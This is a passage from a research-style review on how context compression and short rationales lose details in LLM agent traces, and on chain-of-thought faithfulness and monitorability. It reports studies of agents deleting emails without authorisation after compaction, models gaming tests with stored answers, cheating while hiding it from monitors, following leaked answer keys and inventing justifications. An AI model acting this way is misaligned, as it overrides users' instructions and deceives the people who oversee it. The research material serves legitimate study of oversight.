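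An agent on a long task may compress its history many times. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, measured 197 of these compressions separately. For each one, they restored the agent's environment to its state at that point, then let the agent finish the task nine times with the text from before the compression and nine times with the summary, with no further compression in either condition. They repeated the runs because two runs from identical text can diverge by chance.

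The 15 original runs that failed contained 67 compressions. Of these, 43 did not change the agent's success rate, 20 lowered it and 4 raised it. Another 27 harmful compressions occurred in runs that succeeded anyway. Someone who blamed a failed run's last summary would therefore often blame a harmless one.

Only 11 of the 197 compressions lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. Small effects are less certain, because a difference of one or two successes in nine attempts can easily be luck.

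### Removing and restoring one kind of information

We choose candidates by comparing the trace with the summary in some of the lost cases. The summaries might often omit source attributions ("according to a trade newspaper"), intermediate values such as the size of an unpaid debt, and alternatives rejected in the trace.

A compressed version can fail for reasons other than missing information. *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution* (2026) examined 30 programming tasks that a model could solve with the full code but not with compressed code. The compression had broken the code's syntax in 17 tasks, failed to distinguish well enough between similar segments in 8, and kept code that distracted the model in 5. Restoring the missing text might not help in those last five, since the distracting code would still be there.

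A removal test shows whether the judge needs a particular kind of information, such as attributions. We delete every attribution from the trace, including repetitions, and keep the rest readable. If the judge's verdict becomes wrong, the remaining text was not enough for a correct verdict. We should also delete an equal amount of neutral text from a separate copy of the trace for comparison, because the judge may react to the deletion itself rather than to the missing attributions.

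An add-back test shows whether a kind of information is sufficient to restore the right verdict. For example, we add the attributions to the summary and change nothing else. If this restores the right verdict, the attributions were sufficient when combined with what the summary already contained.

| Deleted from the trace | Added to the summary | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict becomes wrong | Verdict recovers | The judge needs this information, and the summary has everything else it needs |
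| Verdict becomes wrong | Verdict stays wrong | The judge needs this information, but the summary also lacks something else |
| Verdict stays right | Verdict recovers | The trace contains the same cue in another form |
| Verdict stays right | Verdict stays wrong | This information is probably not the cue |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran an add-back test inspired by Yue's report about her inbox. They instructed an agent to suggest emails for deletion but delete none until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message that prompted it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. When the message also restated the instruction, with the same summary and inbox, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

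The missing instruction therefore explains much of the damage. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction, compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it. But 13 violations remained even with the instruction restored. One possible reason is that a summary can also misstate the task. In a session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary presented the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. Restating the instruction in the latest message may also exaggerate the benefit of simply keeping it, because the instruction becomes more prominent than it originally was.

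We can also measure how far a summary preserves the effect of some text. Min, Wu and colleagues did this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026). They kept the latest part of an agent's history word for word, summarised it or left it out, and sampled the agent's next action 24 times in each condition. They then compared these actions with those the agent chose with its full history. After a correction for chance variation, the differences were 0.149 when the latest part was kept word for word, 0.233 when it was summarised and 0.289 when it was left out, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The summary therefore preserved about 40 percent of the effect of keeping the text word for word.

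However, a different action isn't necessarily worse. Min and colleagues also couldn't fully separate missing information from distorted information, or from information the agent had but didn't use.

The restored text has to go into the version that the judge reads. Kwon tried restoring lost stance earlier, in the agent's working notes. A model repaired 8 of 10 notes, but none of the final results changed, because the model put the stance in brackets and the compressor removed it again. Anyone who looked only at the final results might have concluded that the missing stance didn't matter.

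### How many recoveries are due to chance?

In the supplier example, we add each kind of information to the summaries of the 40 lost cases:

| Added to the summary | Right verdicts recovered, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Source attributions | 22 |
| Intermediate values | 7 |
| Rejected alternatives | 5 |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | 4 |
| Nothing (the judge decides again) | 3 |

Three verdicts recovered although the summary hadn't changed. We should expect this because we selected cases that the judge had got wrong from the summary, and some of those mistakes were due to chance. All 40 verdicts were already wrong, so chance can only improve the result when the judge tries again. If each case has a 3 in 40 chance of recovering with an unchanged summary, the probability of at least one recovery is about 96 percent.

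This is why we compare each kind of information with irrelevant text instead of with zero. Attributions recovered 18 more cases than irrelevant text did. Both results come from the same 40 cases, so we can use McNemar's test again. The statistic is smallest if the two sets of recovered cases don't overlap, and even then it is 18² / 26 ≈ 12.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Intermediate values recovered only three more cases than irrelevant text, and rejected alternatives only one more. Chance could easily produce differences that small. Intermediate values and rejected alternatives may still matter in a few cases, but this experiment is too small to show it.

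We can't add the rows together, because two kinds of information may each recover the same case. The three kinds recovered between 22 and 34 different cases, leaving 6 to 18 unexplained. Restoring all three at once would show whether some of those cases need more than one kind.

We also have to add the attributions to the other 160 summaries, including those that already led to the right verdict. If the extra text turned ten right verdicts wrong, the gain of 22 from the 40 lost cases would shrink to a net gain of 12. Testing all 200 cases also removes the bias from testing only the lost cases, because chance can then make verdicts worse as well as better.

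The choice of irrelevant text also affects the result. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, 2026) stopped models partway through their reasoning on multiple-choice questions and had them answer. When they replaced the reasoning with the same amount of reasoning from another question, accuracy fell by 17.8 points on one model and 18.1 on another. Shuffled or random tokens reduced accuracy less. If we padded the summaries with notes about other suppliers, the padding might mislead the judge and make the attributions look better by comparison. Neutral sentences from the same trace would be a fairer control.

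Finally, we test the attributions on fresh cases, because we picked the candidates after reading some of the 40 lost cases and they may fit those cases unusually well. Kwon used a second set of 60 claims for the same reason when testing labelled fields. Before running the test, we write down a prediction, for example that attributions will raise accuracy by at least five points more than irrelevant text does.

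Min and colleagues checked their diagnoses of individual compressions by using harmful compressions from one set of tasks to revise the compressor's instructions, then trying the new instructions on 168 other tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 78.6 to 84.7 percent, about the same as the 84.1 percent it achieved without compression. This suggests that the diagnoses were useful overall, but it doesn't confirm each one.

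### Searching by halves

When there is no obvious candidate, we can take a lost case and divide the text that the compressor removed into passages. If restoring all of them brings back the right verdict, we restore only half. We keep whichever half works, split it again and continue until one passage is left. This takes at most eight tests for 16 passages and at most 20 for 1,024.

Programmers use a fuller version of this search, called *delta debugging*, to find the part of an input that makes a program fail. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) credits the standard algorithm to Zeller and Hildebrandt and uses it to shorten prompts. *SkillReducer* (2026) applies delta debugging to descriptions of an agent's skills, which it divides into clauses. Clauses suit our purpose better than tokens because each one makes sense by itself.

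Simple halving fails when the judge needs two passages together. Suppose there are eight passages. Passage 2 names the firm that reported the insolvency, and passage 7 explains that the firm is a competitor. The judge needs both to know to be suspicious, but they fall in different halves, so neither half alone restores the verdict.

Delta debugging can often solve this problem. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes how the algorithm also tries leaving out one piece at a time, and uses smaller pieces when nothing works. Here it would divide the text into four pairs of passages and find that it can drop passages 3 and 4. It would then drop the others in the same way until only 2 and 7 remained. This takes more tests than finding a single cue.

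Cues that cancel each other are harder. Delta debugging relies on monotonicity, which means that once a set of passages restores the verdict, adding more passages never undoes it. Suppose the removed text includes these three statements:

- A newspaper reported the insolvency, but nobody has confirmed it.
- An official register lists a bankruptcy under the supplier's name.
- The register entry is about a different company with the same name.

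The judge decides to phone the supplier whether it sees all three statements or only the newspaper statement. If the register entry is added to the newspaper statement without the mistaken identity, the judge cancels. The search may stop at the newspaper statement, without revealing that a summary that mentions the register must also mention the mistaken identity. Redundant cues cause a milder problem, because the search finds one and misses the rest.

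The search is also sensitive to chance, since one wrong verdict can send it into the wrong half. Repeating every test is the safest solution but takes many calls to the judge. Min and colleagues saved runs by testing each compression once with and once without its summary, then giving further runs only to the half of the compressions that seemed most harmful. After at most three pairs of runs, they kept the compressions whose average harm exceeded a threshold. But this method can miss a harmful compression if its first pair of runs happens to go well.

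### Planting a known cue

A *planted cue* is a hint we put into the input ourselves, so we know from the start what to look for. Chua and Evans (2025) applied this design to reasoning models in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* and credited the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023).

Chua and Evans asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer and checked whether its trace described the hint's influence. DeepSeek R1's traces described it in 59 percent of these cases.

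Chua and Evans found that about 1 to 5 percent of answers switched without a hint, because of chance or small changes in wording, while hints caused switches about 10 to 30 percent of the time. At worst, half the switches that seem to come from a weak hint could be due to chance or wording instead.

The original study didn't cover summaries, but we can extend its design by compressing the traces and checking whether they still mention the hint. Only traces that mentioned the hint before compression can lose it, so at R1's rate of mentioning it, 100 switched answers would give about 59 traces to check for cue loss.

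We also need cases where the hint had no influence, in order to count false alarms. Recall is the share of influenced answers whose text mentions the hint, and precision is the share of mentions that come from influenced answers. Chua and Evans combine them in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier example of the leaked answer key, precision rises slightly from 0.90 with the traces to 0.94 with the summaries, but recall falls from 0.88 to 0.32. The F1 score falls from 0.89 to 0.48, showing a loss that is not visible from precision alone.

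Wang and colleagues used standing instructions instead of hints. They added 15 different instructions, one at a time, to each of 150 long records of chats, tool use and online research. They then asked questions that each had one answer that followed the instruction and one that didn't. The compactors they tested kept only 17 percent of the instructions on average.

A model may follow an instruction that it has never seen, simply because it would have behaved that way anyway. Wang and colleagues corrected for this with a score they call effective retention:

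effective retention = (c − n) / (a − n)

Here c is the rate of compliance after compaction, n is the rate when nobody gives the instruction, and a is the rate when the instruction is added after compaction. If these rates were 60, 50 and 90 percent, effective retention would be 10 / 40, or 25 percent. Reporting only the 60 percent would make the compactor look much better than it was.

Chua and Evans acknowledge that planted cues are artificial. A professor's opinion at the start of a question may be easier for a compressor to detect than a doubt buried in a long trace, so natural cues could be lost at a different rate.

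### Scoring mentions without hiding the result

Searching for words is the easiest way to score mentions. *Lie to Me* (2026) first looks for phrases such as "the professor thinks" and, if it finds none, has three language models vote. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint while reasoning independently, or mention it only to reject it. Word matching can therefore count too many traces as admitting the hint's influence, and it can also count too few, as it did when Kwon's compressor reworded a hedge.

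Chua and Evans used a language model as the scorer, with a strict rule that the trace had to describe how the hint changed the answer, not just repeat the hint. They found that changing the scorer's instructions changed the rates, but by similar amounts for all the models they compared. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a language model's scores matched human labels 80 percent of the time. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared three scoring methods on the same 10,276 cases and found that the result depended on the method.

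The right scoring rule depends on what the judge has to decide. A mention of the hint is enough if the judge only has to identify that it was present, but if the judge must decide whether the hint influenced the answer, the text may need to describe that influence. In either case, we have to score traces and summaries by the same rule, because a change of rule could look like cue loss.

Mistakes in the scoring software can create or enlarge an effect. In Kwon's early runs, the model that read the stored memories had to reply in a fixed data format. When a memory contained two expressions of stance, the model often listed both in a way that broke the format. The software couldn't read these replies, so it recorded the stance as lost in the memories where it had most clearly survived.

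The error affected 6 percent of the trials. Bracketed notes produced more of the unreadable replies, so the error made brackets look worse than they were. The apparent advantage of labelled fields fell from 9.3 points to 4.0 when Kwon fixed the error and reran the same design. These figures come from a smaller, easier test than the 60-claim experiment, so they don't affect its results.

Another early run showed no difference between the formats because the compressor had lengthened the notes, from 60 characters on average to 90. Kwon later set tighter length limits, saved every raw reply from the model reader and counted how many the software had trouble reading. In the main experiments, 33 of 4,104 replies had to be read with a backup method, and none were unusable.

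## How can short notes be written so that the needed details survive?

A compressor can easily drop a detail that its instructions don't mention, and the standard instructions are usually written with one reader in view. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, prompts the model to write a "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task", according to the copy of the prompt in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026). The prompt lists what to include: progress, key decisions, constraints, user preferences, next steps and critical data. A model could follow that list closely and still write only "supplier insolvent", because the list doesn't include how well supported each claim is.

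The easiest fix is to change the instructions. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026), language models shortened paragraphs to about a quarter of their length for a reader who would later have to answer questions "that are not known yet". Another model answered those questions better from the summaries than from paragraphs with sentences deleted at random. Random deletion is a weak baseline, though, so we can't tell how much the wording of the instruction helped.

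### Notes that a model can continue from

Kontonis and colleagues developed a more thorough method for *Memento*, which trains models to replace stretches of their reasoning with terse notes. They first asked a leading model to divide whole traces into blocks, but it did this badly. They then broke the job into smaller steps:

1. A program splits the trace into sentences and keeps code and long formulas whole.
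2. A language model scores each gap between sentences from 0 (the middle of a thought) to 3 (a major change of direction).
3. An algorithm chooses where to cut, favouring high-scoring gaps and blocks of similar size.
4. A language model writes a note for each block, with instructions to keep everything later steps need and to derive nothing new.
5. A judge model scores the note and lists what is missing, and the compressor revises it.

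The judge gives up to 10 points:

| What the judge looks for | Points |
|---|---|
| Formulas copied exactly | 3 |
| Important numbers | 2 |
| Methods named | 2 |
| Outcomes of any checks | 1 |
| Confirmed findings only | 1 |
| Results before process | 1 |

Only 28 percent of first attempts reached the pass mark of 8, compared with 92 percent after revision. One first attempt described how to calculate the chance that two basketball teams are tied at three wins each after six games but left out the formula. The judge gave it a 5 and asked for the formula, and the revised note scored 8. A model that had no part in producing the notes also rated the revised ones higher, at 7.47 on average compared with 5.04, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single judge.

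The resulting data set contains 228,000 traces from mathematics, science and coding, with notes about one sixth as long as the reasoning they replace. Kontonis and colleagues trained models on 31,000 of these traces in two stages. The models could read everything in the first stage, but in the second they lost access to each block of reasoning once they had written its note.

Average accuracy across five groups of tests fell by 3.5 percentage points for a model with 32 billion parameters and by 6.3 points for one with 8 billion. The peak memory needed for earlier text fell by more than half. Some of the lost accuracy came from training on traces written by a different model. Compared with models trained on the same traces without notes, accuracy was about 1.7 and 3.3 points lower, respectively.

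Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers recovered much of the accuracy the smaller model had lost. The model's accuracy on a 2026 mathematics competition rose from 57.3 to 64.9 percent, close to the original model's 66.8. On graduate-level science questions it rose from 55.8 to 62.9 percent, slightly above the original's 61.4. The original model didn't receive the same extra training, so this comparison favours *Memento*. The model also began to write fewer and longer blocks, which saves less memory, until Kontonis and colleagues capped the length of the blocks.

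Commercial developers have started to train models in compaction too. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that compaction was part of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's training.

A note can contain enough for a model to continue but still omit details an auditor needs. Kontonis and colleagues tell the compressor to keep important rejected attempts, but their judge's rubric rewards notes that exclude wrong intermediate steps, which an auditor may need, and deducts a point for describing the process. The rubric would give no points for a remark that an answer matches a leaked key.

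The model also uses information that isn't in the text of its notes, so anyone who has only the notes has less information than the model did. The model can still read the block while it writes the note, and the internal states it computes for the note retain some information from the block. When Kontonis and colleagues recomputed those states from the notes' text alone, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 66.1 to 50.8 percent. In another test, they hid a random five-digit passcode in a block and examined the states of a later note, written when the model could no longer read that block. From those states, a small network guessed 26.7 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 10 percent expected by chance.

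### Fields that a program can check

Kwon found that labelled fields preserve stance better than brackets when a compressor has little room. Fields also make a record easier to check. Kwon's format has four of them, shown here with the supplier example and an invented date:

```
CLAIM: The supplier is insolvent
SOURCE: trade newspaper
CERTAINTY: unverified
AS_OF: 3 March 2026
```

The certainty field can contain "asserted", "hedged", "rumor" or "unverified". A program compares the record with the original text using three rules:

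- If the original hedges the claim, the certainty can't be "asserted".
- If the original names a speaker, the source can't be empty.
- If the original dates the claim, the date can't be empty.

The program rejects any record that lacks one of these fields. If the compressor had marked the insolvency as "asserted", the program would find "reportedly" in the trace and flag the record.

These rules are better at catching missing information than wrong information. A record that wrongly gave the source as "the supplier's accountant" would pass, because the field isn't empty. The program also relies on lists of English words to find hedges in the original, so it could miss a doubt such as "the bank hasn't answered our question".

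The single source field is also a weakness when sources disagree, as with the Helsinki and Berlin offices. In that example, a record that named only the sales team could pass all three rules and still hide the disagreement. We could write one record per source, but a compressor with limited space might still drop one of the records.

In a pilot, a model filled in all four fields in each of ten records. After compression into ordinary prose, seven of the ten memories passed Kwon's software check, compared with three when the notes didn't use the fields. Kwon draws no conclusion from such a small test.

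Restoring the stance in ordinary prose before compression was less promising. When Kwon tried this, it changed none of the final results and used 23.4 percent more input tokens. The stance survived compression in three of the four repaired notes that happened to put it on a labelled line, and in none of the four that used brackets. These notes also differed in wording and length, so Kwon then compared the formats under controlled conditions.

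### Quoting instead of rewriting

A compressor can also preserve the meaning of a statement by copying it word for word. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who tells a model, "Please use type hints everywhere." Type hints are labels in code that show what kind of data to expect. A summary might turn this into "the user prefers type hints", which loses "everywhere" and makes the instruction sound optional. In tests on invented conversations, a system that retrieved the original words recovered such details exactly in 91 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for a system that summarised them.

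An then compared two kinds of memory on longer conversations, with the same search method and the same model answering the questions. One memory stored passages of the conversation word for word, and the other stored facts that a language model had extracted:

| Test | Original passages | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| 699 questions about ten long conversations | 43.9% | 28.0% |
| 500 questions, each with its own long history | 67.4% | 45.4% |

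Adding quotations to a summary isn't enough to preserve the needed details. Each extracted fact came with a short quotation from the conversation, but the extracting model had to choose what to store before it knew the questions, and a quotation can't help with a fact the model didn't select. In one control experiment, An attributes 6.6 points of a 16.3-point gap to the size of the stored pieces and most of the rest to lost wording.

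Searching the original passages cost 65 percent more per question than searching extracted facts, because the answering model had more to read. But it also produced more correct answers, so the cost per thousand correct answers was similar, at $12.50 for passages and $11.90 for facts. When it searched passages, though, the system was worse at declining questions that the conversation didn't answer.

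Extracted facts can work well when the writer knows what kinds of fact people will need. In a test where An had written each fact to fit the extractor's categories, extracted facts led to a passing answer on 81 percent of questions that combined several facts, compared with about 25 percent for original passages. Storing both extracted facts and original passages did not detectably reduce accuracy on the ten long conversations.

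In *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (2026), a compressor paraphrases the decision from a conversation between a person and an agent, but copies error messages, parameter names and file paths exactly. The system also keeps the full conversation for anyone who needs to look further. We could handle the supplier example in the same way, by summarising the argument and copying the sentence that contains "reportedly".

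### Linking notes to the original

If each line of a note links to its source, the reader can see what the compressor left out. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace an agent's evidence, explains that a system has to record the source when it writes the memory, because otherwise a later reader can inspect its wording but not the evidence behind it. The survey also recommends marking whether each entry is an observation, an extracted fact, an inference or a revision.

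In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested links between summaries and their source text in a memory system called TierMem. TierMem stores a conversation in unchanging pages of about 1,000 tokens and links each summary to the pages it came from. When a question arrives, a small model reads the relevant summaries and decides whether they are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the system opens the linked pages and searches further if necessary.

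| What the system reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% |
| Summaries, then original pages when needed | 85.1% |
| Original pages every time | 87.3% |

Zhu, Chen and colleagues report that reading the pages only when needed reduced input by 54.1 percent compared with reading them every time. The reduction is about 46 percent if we also count the text read by the small model that decides when the pages are needed.

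Most of the gain over summaries came from keeping the original. Without the links, the system searched all the pages by keyword and still reached 83.6 percent. The links added 1.5 points overall, and 4.2 points on the questions where the system consulted the pages.

Of the questions that needed the original pages, the small model sent 71.7 percent to them. It sees only the question and the summaries, so it can't easily notice an omission that leaves no sign. If a summary says "dietary preferences" and the question is whether a snack is safe, the vague wording suggests that the original might mention an allergy. "Supplier insolvent" gives no such hint, so a reader may never open the link unless a certainty field gives them a reason to.

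*LMLineage* (2026) extends links through several rounds of compaction by estimating how much of each sentence came from each earlier text. In one demonstration, after an agent runs a destructive command, a user clicks on the sentence that led to it and finds the malicious web text that introduced that sentence. This would help an auditor investigating the payment to the attacker's account. The developers are still measuring how using the system to clean up memories affects token use and task completion.

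### Keeping the full trace

An auditor often doesn't know in advance what to look for, so the safest choice is to keep everything the model wrote. A trace of 20,000 tokens takes up roughly 80 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit on an ordinary hard drive. But a person would need about an hour to read just one, so auditors need links, a search tool or an automated monitor to find the relevant part.

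Privacy is harder to manage because traces can repeat passwords, medical details and private messages that a summary would have omitted. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) warns that retrieving exact history can worsen privacy leaks and expose commands that somebody could run. It recommends access controls, redaction and limits on how long to keep the text. These precautions can also remove evidence, leaving an auditor with links to deleted pages.

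Customers who don't receive the raw trace can still save the model's inputs, its tool results and any summaries they get.

### Training the trace to be more informative

Notes can't preserve a cue that the model never wrote in its trace. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) therefore train the model to write traces that reveal more about its output. They aim to make traces more *monitorable*, meaning that a reader can predict properties of the model's behaviour from them.

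They don't specify which properties, because developers can't anticipate every kind of misbehaviour. Instead, they reward the information that the trace Z carries about the output O beyond what the prompt X already reveals, which is I(O;Z|X). To estimate this, they sample several traces and outputs for the same prompt and check how well each output fits its own trace compared with the others. For output oᵢ and its trace zᵢ, in a group of n, the reward is

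rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are four traces, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the part in brackets is log(0.8/0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the output were equally likely after every trace, the reward would be zero, because the trace would reveal nothing about which output was coming.

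Training also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of traces, so that it concentrates on the others. A penalty discourages the model from changing the output that follows a given trace. Without it, the model could develop a private code in which harmless-looking words stand for particular outputs. Training doesn't use any monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

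Anwar and colleagues first trained a model with 120 billion parameters to write shorter traces, which made them less complete and harder to follow according to a judge model. They then applied their method:

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

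The underlying changes are small. On the science questions, compression lowered the average score from 3.794 to 3.480 out of 4. The published figures are also inconsistent. An appendix gives the recovered model 3.465 on the same questions, below the compressed model's score before recovery. The two scores may come from separate rounds of judging, but the percentages are uncertain until someone reconciles the scores.

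The new training method recovered only part of the accuracy lost to compression. On competition mathematics, compression had lowered accuracy from 77.9 to 58.8 percent, and the method raised it to 64.2 percent.

Another experiment started with a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide this from a monitor. Training with a penalty reduced its cheating from 86.3 to 26.6 percent of solutions. The share of cheats the monitor caught rose from 1.4 to 37.4 percent, so it still missed most of them, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5 percent of cheats, but false alarms reached 20.1 percent and the model solved far fewer tasks honestly.

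Only someone who can train the model can use this method, and Anwar and colleagues have tested it mainly on models with deliberately induced faults. It also rewards information about the output. The output may not show the influence of a leaked key, so the reward doesn't specifically encourage the model to mention the key. Even if the trace mentions it, a compressor can still drop it.

### Choosing by reader

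For a model continuing its own task, a good starting point is a state note that copies formulas, values and file paths exactly and quotes the user's standing instructions word for word. If the task is long, the model should also have a way to reopen the original text.

If the judge's question is already known, the compressor should receive it before writing the notes. It should then record each claim with its source, certainty and date, and quote the passages most likely to decide the verdict. If the questions will come later, it is better to keep the original passages and let the judge search them.

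For an auditor, keeping the full trace under access controls is a better first step than improving the notes. Links and labelled fields then help the auditor find the right passage. A developer who trains the model can also try to make its traces more informative, though this is still experimental.

When the same work has several readers, writing each of them a separate note from the stored original is safer than writing one note for everyone. Add-back tests on real cases can show whether each note contains enough for its reader.

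## Is a short rationale a faithful record of how the answer was reached?

Careful notes can preserve everything the reader needs from a trace, but the trace itself may leave out part of what produced the answer. Suppose the purchasing department's folder also contains an email in which the finance director complains about the supplier. The email tips the model towards cancelling the contract, but the model discusses only the insolvency in its trace. Even if the compressor copied that trace word for word, the head of purchasing wouldn't learn that the email had affected the answer.

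A trace or rationale is *faithful* if it reflects the factors that produced the answer. Information about those factors can go missing at either arrow:

computation inside the model → trace → short rationale

A perfect compressor would make the rationale faithful to the trace, but the trace itself may omit something that influenced the answer. In the leaked answer key example, the key influenced 50 answers, but only 44 of their traces mentioned it. A perfect compressor would keep all 44 mentions, but the other six rationales would still omit the key.

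### Hints that reach the trace but not the answer

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured something close to the gap between trace and rationale. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions containing planted cues that pointed to a wrong option. There were six kinds of cue, including a professor's opinion and a stolen answer key. The models chose the cued option in 10,506 of about 35,000 responses. Young then searched each trace and the user-visible answer for words related to the cue, such as "professor" or "stolen".

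| Where hint-related words appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

When the trace contained such words, the answer omitted them 63 percent of the time. Models differed widely, with the words appearing only in the trace in 19.6 percent of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash.

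Young also read more than 60 of the cases. Models that rarely disclosed hints most often answered with only a letter. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly reasoned that A was right, noticed that the answer key had C, and decided to go with C, but the user would have seen only "C".

Sometimes the model made up a reason. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 noted in its trace that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. The hint pointed to D, and in its answer the model defended D by arguing that diabetics produce more dilute urine, so fewer minerals build up on the catheter. That argument appears nowhere in the trace. Nothing in the answer warns the user that the argument was invented, whereas an answer that is only a letter visibly lacks reasons.

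The 55.4 percent is not an estimate of how often summaries lose cues, because nobody had asked these models to summarise their reasoning, and many gave no reasons at all. A summariser told to record every influence might do much better.

Keyword matching may exaggerate the difference between long traces and short answers, because some of the search words, including "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", could easily turn up by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens. Young also counted every answer that matched the hinted option, so some may have been mistakes that the model would have made without the hint.

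Chance matches are less likely to explain the differences between models, because most models' traces contained the words at similar rates. According to *Lie to Me*, Young's companion paper, the words appeared in 93.0 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and none of its answers, but in 99.3 percent of Qwen3.5-27B's traces and 79.9 percent of its answers. Disclosure in the answer therefore depends heavily on the model.

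### Displayed summaries

Researchers using hosted models can't always tell whether they have received the raw trace or a summary. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of methods for governing AI systems in use, lists raw reasoning as one of three display settings at Anthropic, and *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists it as available to developers for the older Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic's newest models return only an empty field or a summary written by a different model. A researcher who relied on the wrong description could score a summariser's text as the model's own.

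If we test honesty by checking whether the displayed text mentions a hint, a summariser that drops the mention makes the model look less honest than its trace was. A summary can also make the model look more honest. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summaries may remove hedging and self-correction while adding unsupported claims or making the reasoning seem more coherent. A difference in honesty scores between two companies' models could therefore come from their summarisers.

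*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden reasoning was more detailed than the summaries shown to customers. We can't tell from length alone how many honesty verdicts would change, because most of the extra detail might be unrelated to the hint.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing models whose full traces are available. Young tested only open-weight models, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared the company's own models with models from other developers that provide full traces.

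### Does the answer depend on the trace?

The gap between a model's computation and its trace is harder to measure, because nobody can simply read the computation and compare it with the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) examines which route information takes to the answer. A model can still read the prompt when it writes its answer, so a hint in the prompt can affect the answer either through the trace or directly.

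Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and O the answer. Jia and colleagues set three requirements for a faithful trace:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace is enough to predict the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(O|Z) is low.
- **Completeness:** once we have the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing to our prediction, so I(X;O|Z) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

If a hint changes the answer but not the trace, the trace is incomplete, because knowing the hint still helps us predict the answer after we have read the trace.

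To estimate sufficiency, Jia and colleagues have a separate model predict the answer from the trace and measure how uncertain the prediction is. For the other two requirements, they block the original model's access to the prompt or the trace while it writes the answer, and measure how far the answer's probabilities shift. They also use gradients to compare how sensitive the answer is to tokens in the prompt and in the trace.

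They checked these measures on two models, using science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four leading language models judged that Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 percent of cases, compared with 54.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the uncertainty and gradient measures, but the test of necessity, which blocked access to the trace, gave the opposite ranking. With only two models to rank, a meaningless measure would match the judges' ranking half the time, so this agreement is weak support for the uncertainty and gradient measures.

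Jia and colleagues also changed training so that only the positions in the trace contribute directly to each update. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics this way still followed wrong hints about as often as a normally trained model. But its traces continued to disclose the hints as training went on, while the other model's traces did so less and less.

The results were similar for code repair. Models learned to pass the visible tests with a table of stored answers instead of fixing the program. After ordinary training, their traces almost never revealed this plan. The new method made the plan much more visible but didn't stop the cheating.

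### Influence that the trace never names

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) found that a trace can leave out something that mattered to the answer, even when the model can't reach that answer without the trace.

In the clearest test by Bürger and colleagues, Qwen3-8B read patient records with 22 attributes and diagnosed one of ten thyroid conditions. They focused on cases where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the right diagnosis without a reasoning trace, so the trace couldn't be a justification for an answer the model already had.

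They then deleted one attribute from the record and had the model diagnose the patient again many times. Let p₁ be the share of correct answers with the attribute and p₀ the share without it. If p₁ is higher, the attribute must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers given with it:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if the model is right 50 percent of the time with the attribute and 40 percent without it, the attribute influenced at least 10/50, or 20 percent, of the correct answers. We would therefore expect at least 20 percent of the traces for correct answers to use the attribute.

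The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent. The models almost never gave either as a reason in their traces. Merely repeating the attribute didn't count, because models often restate the whole record before they start to reason.

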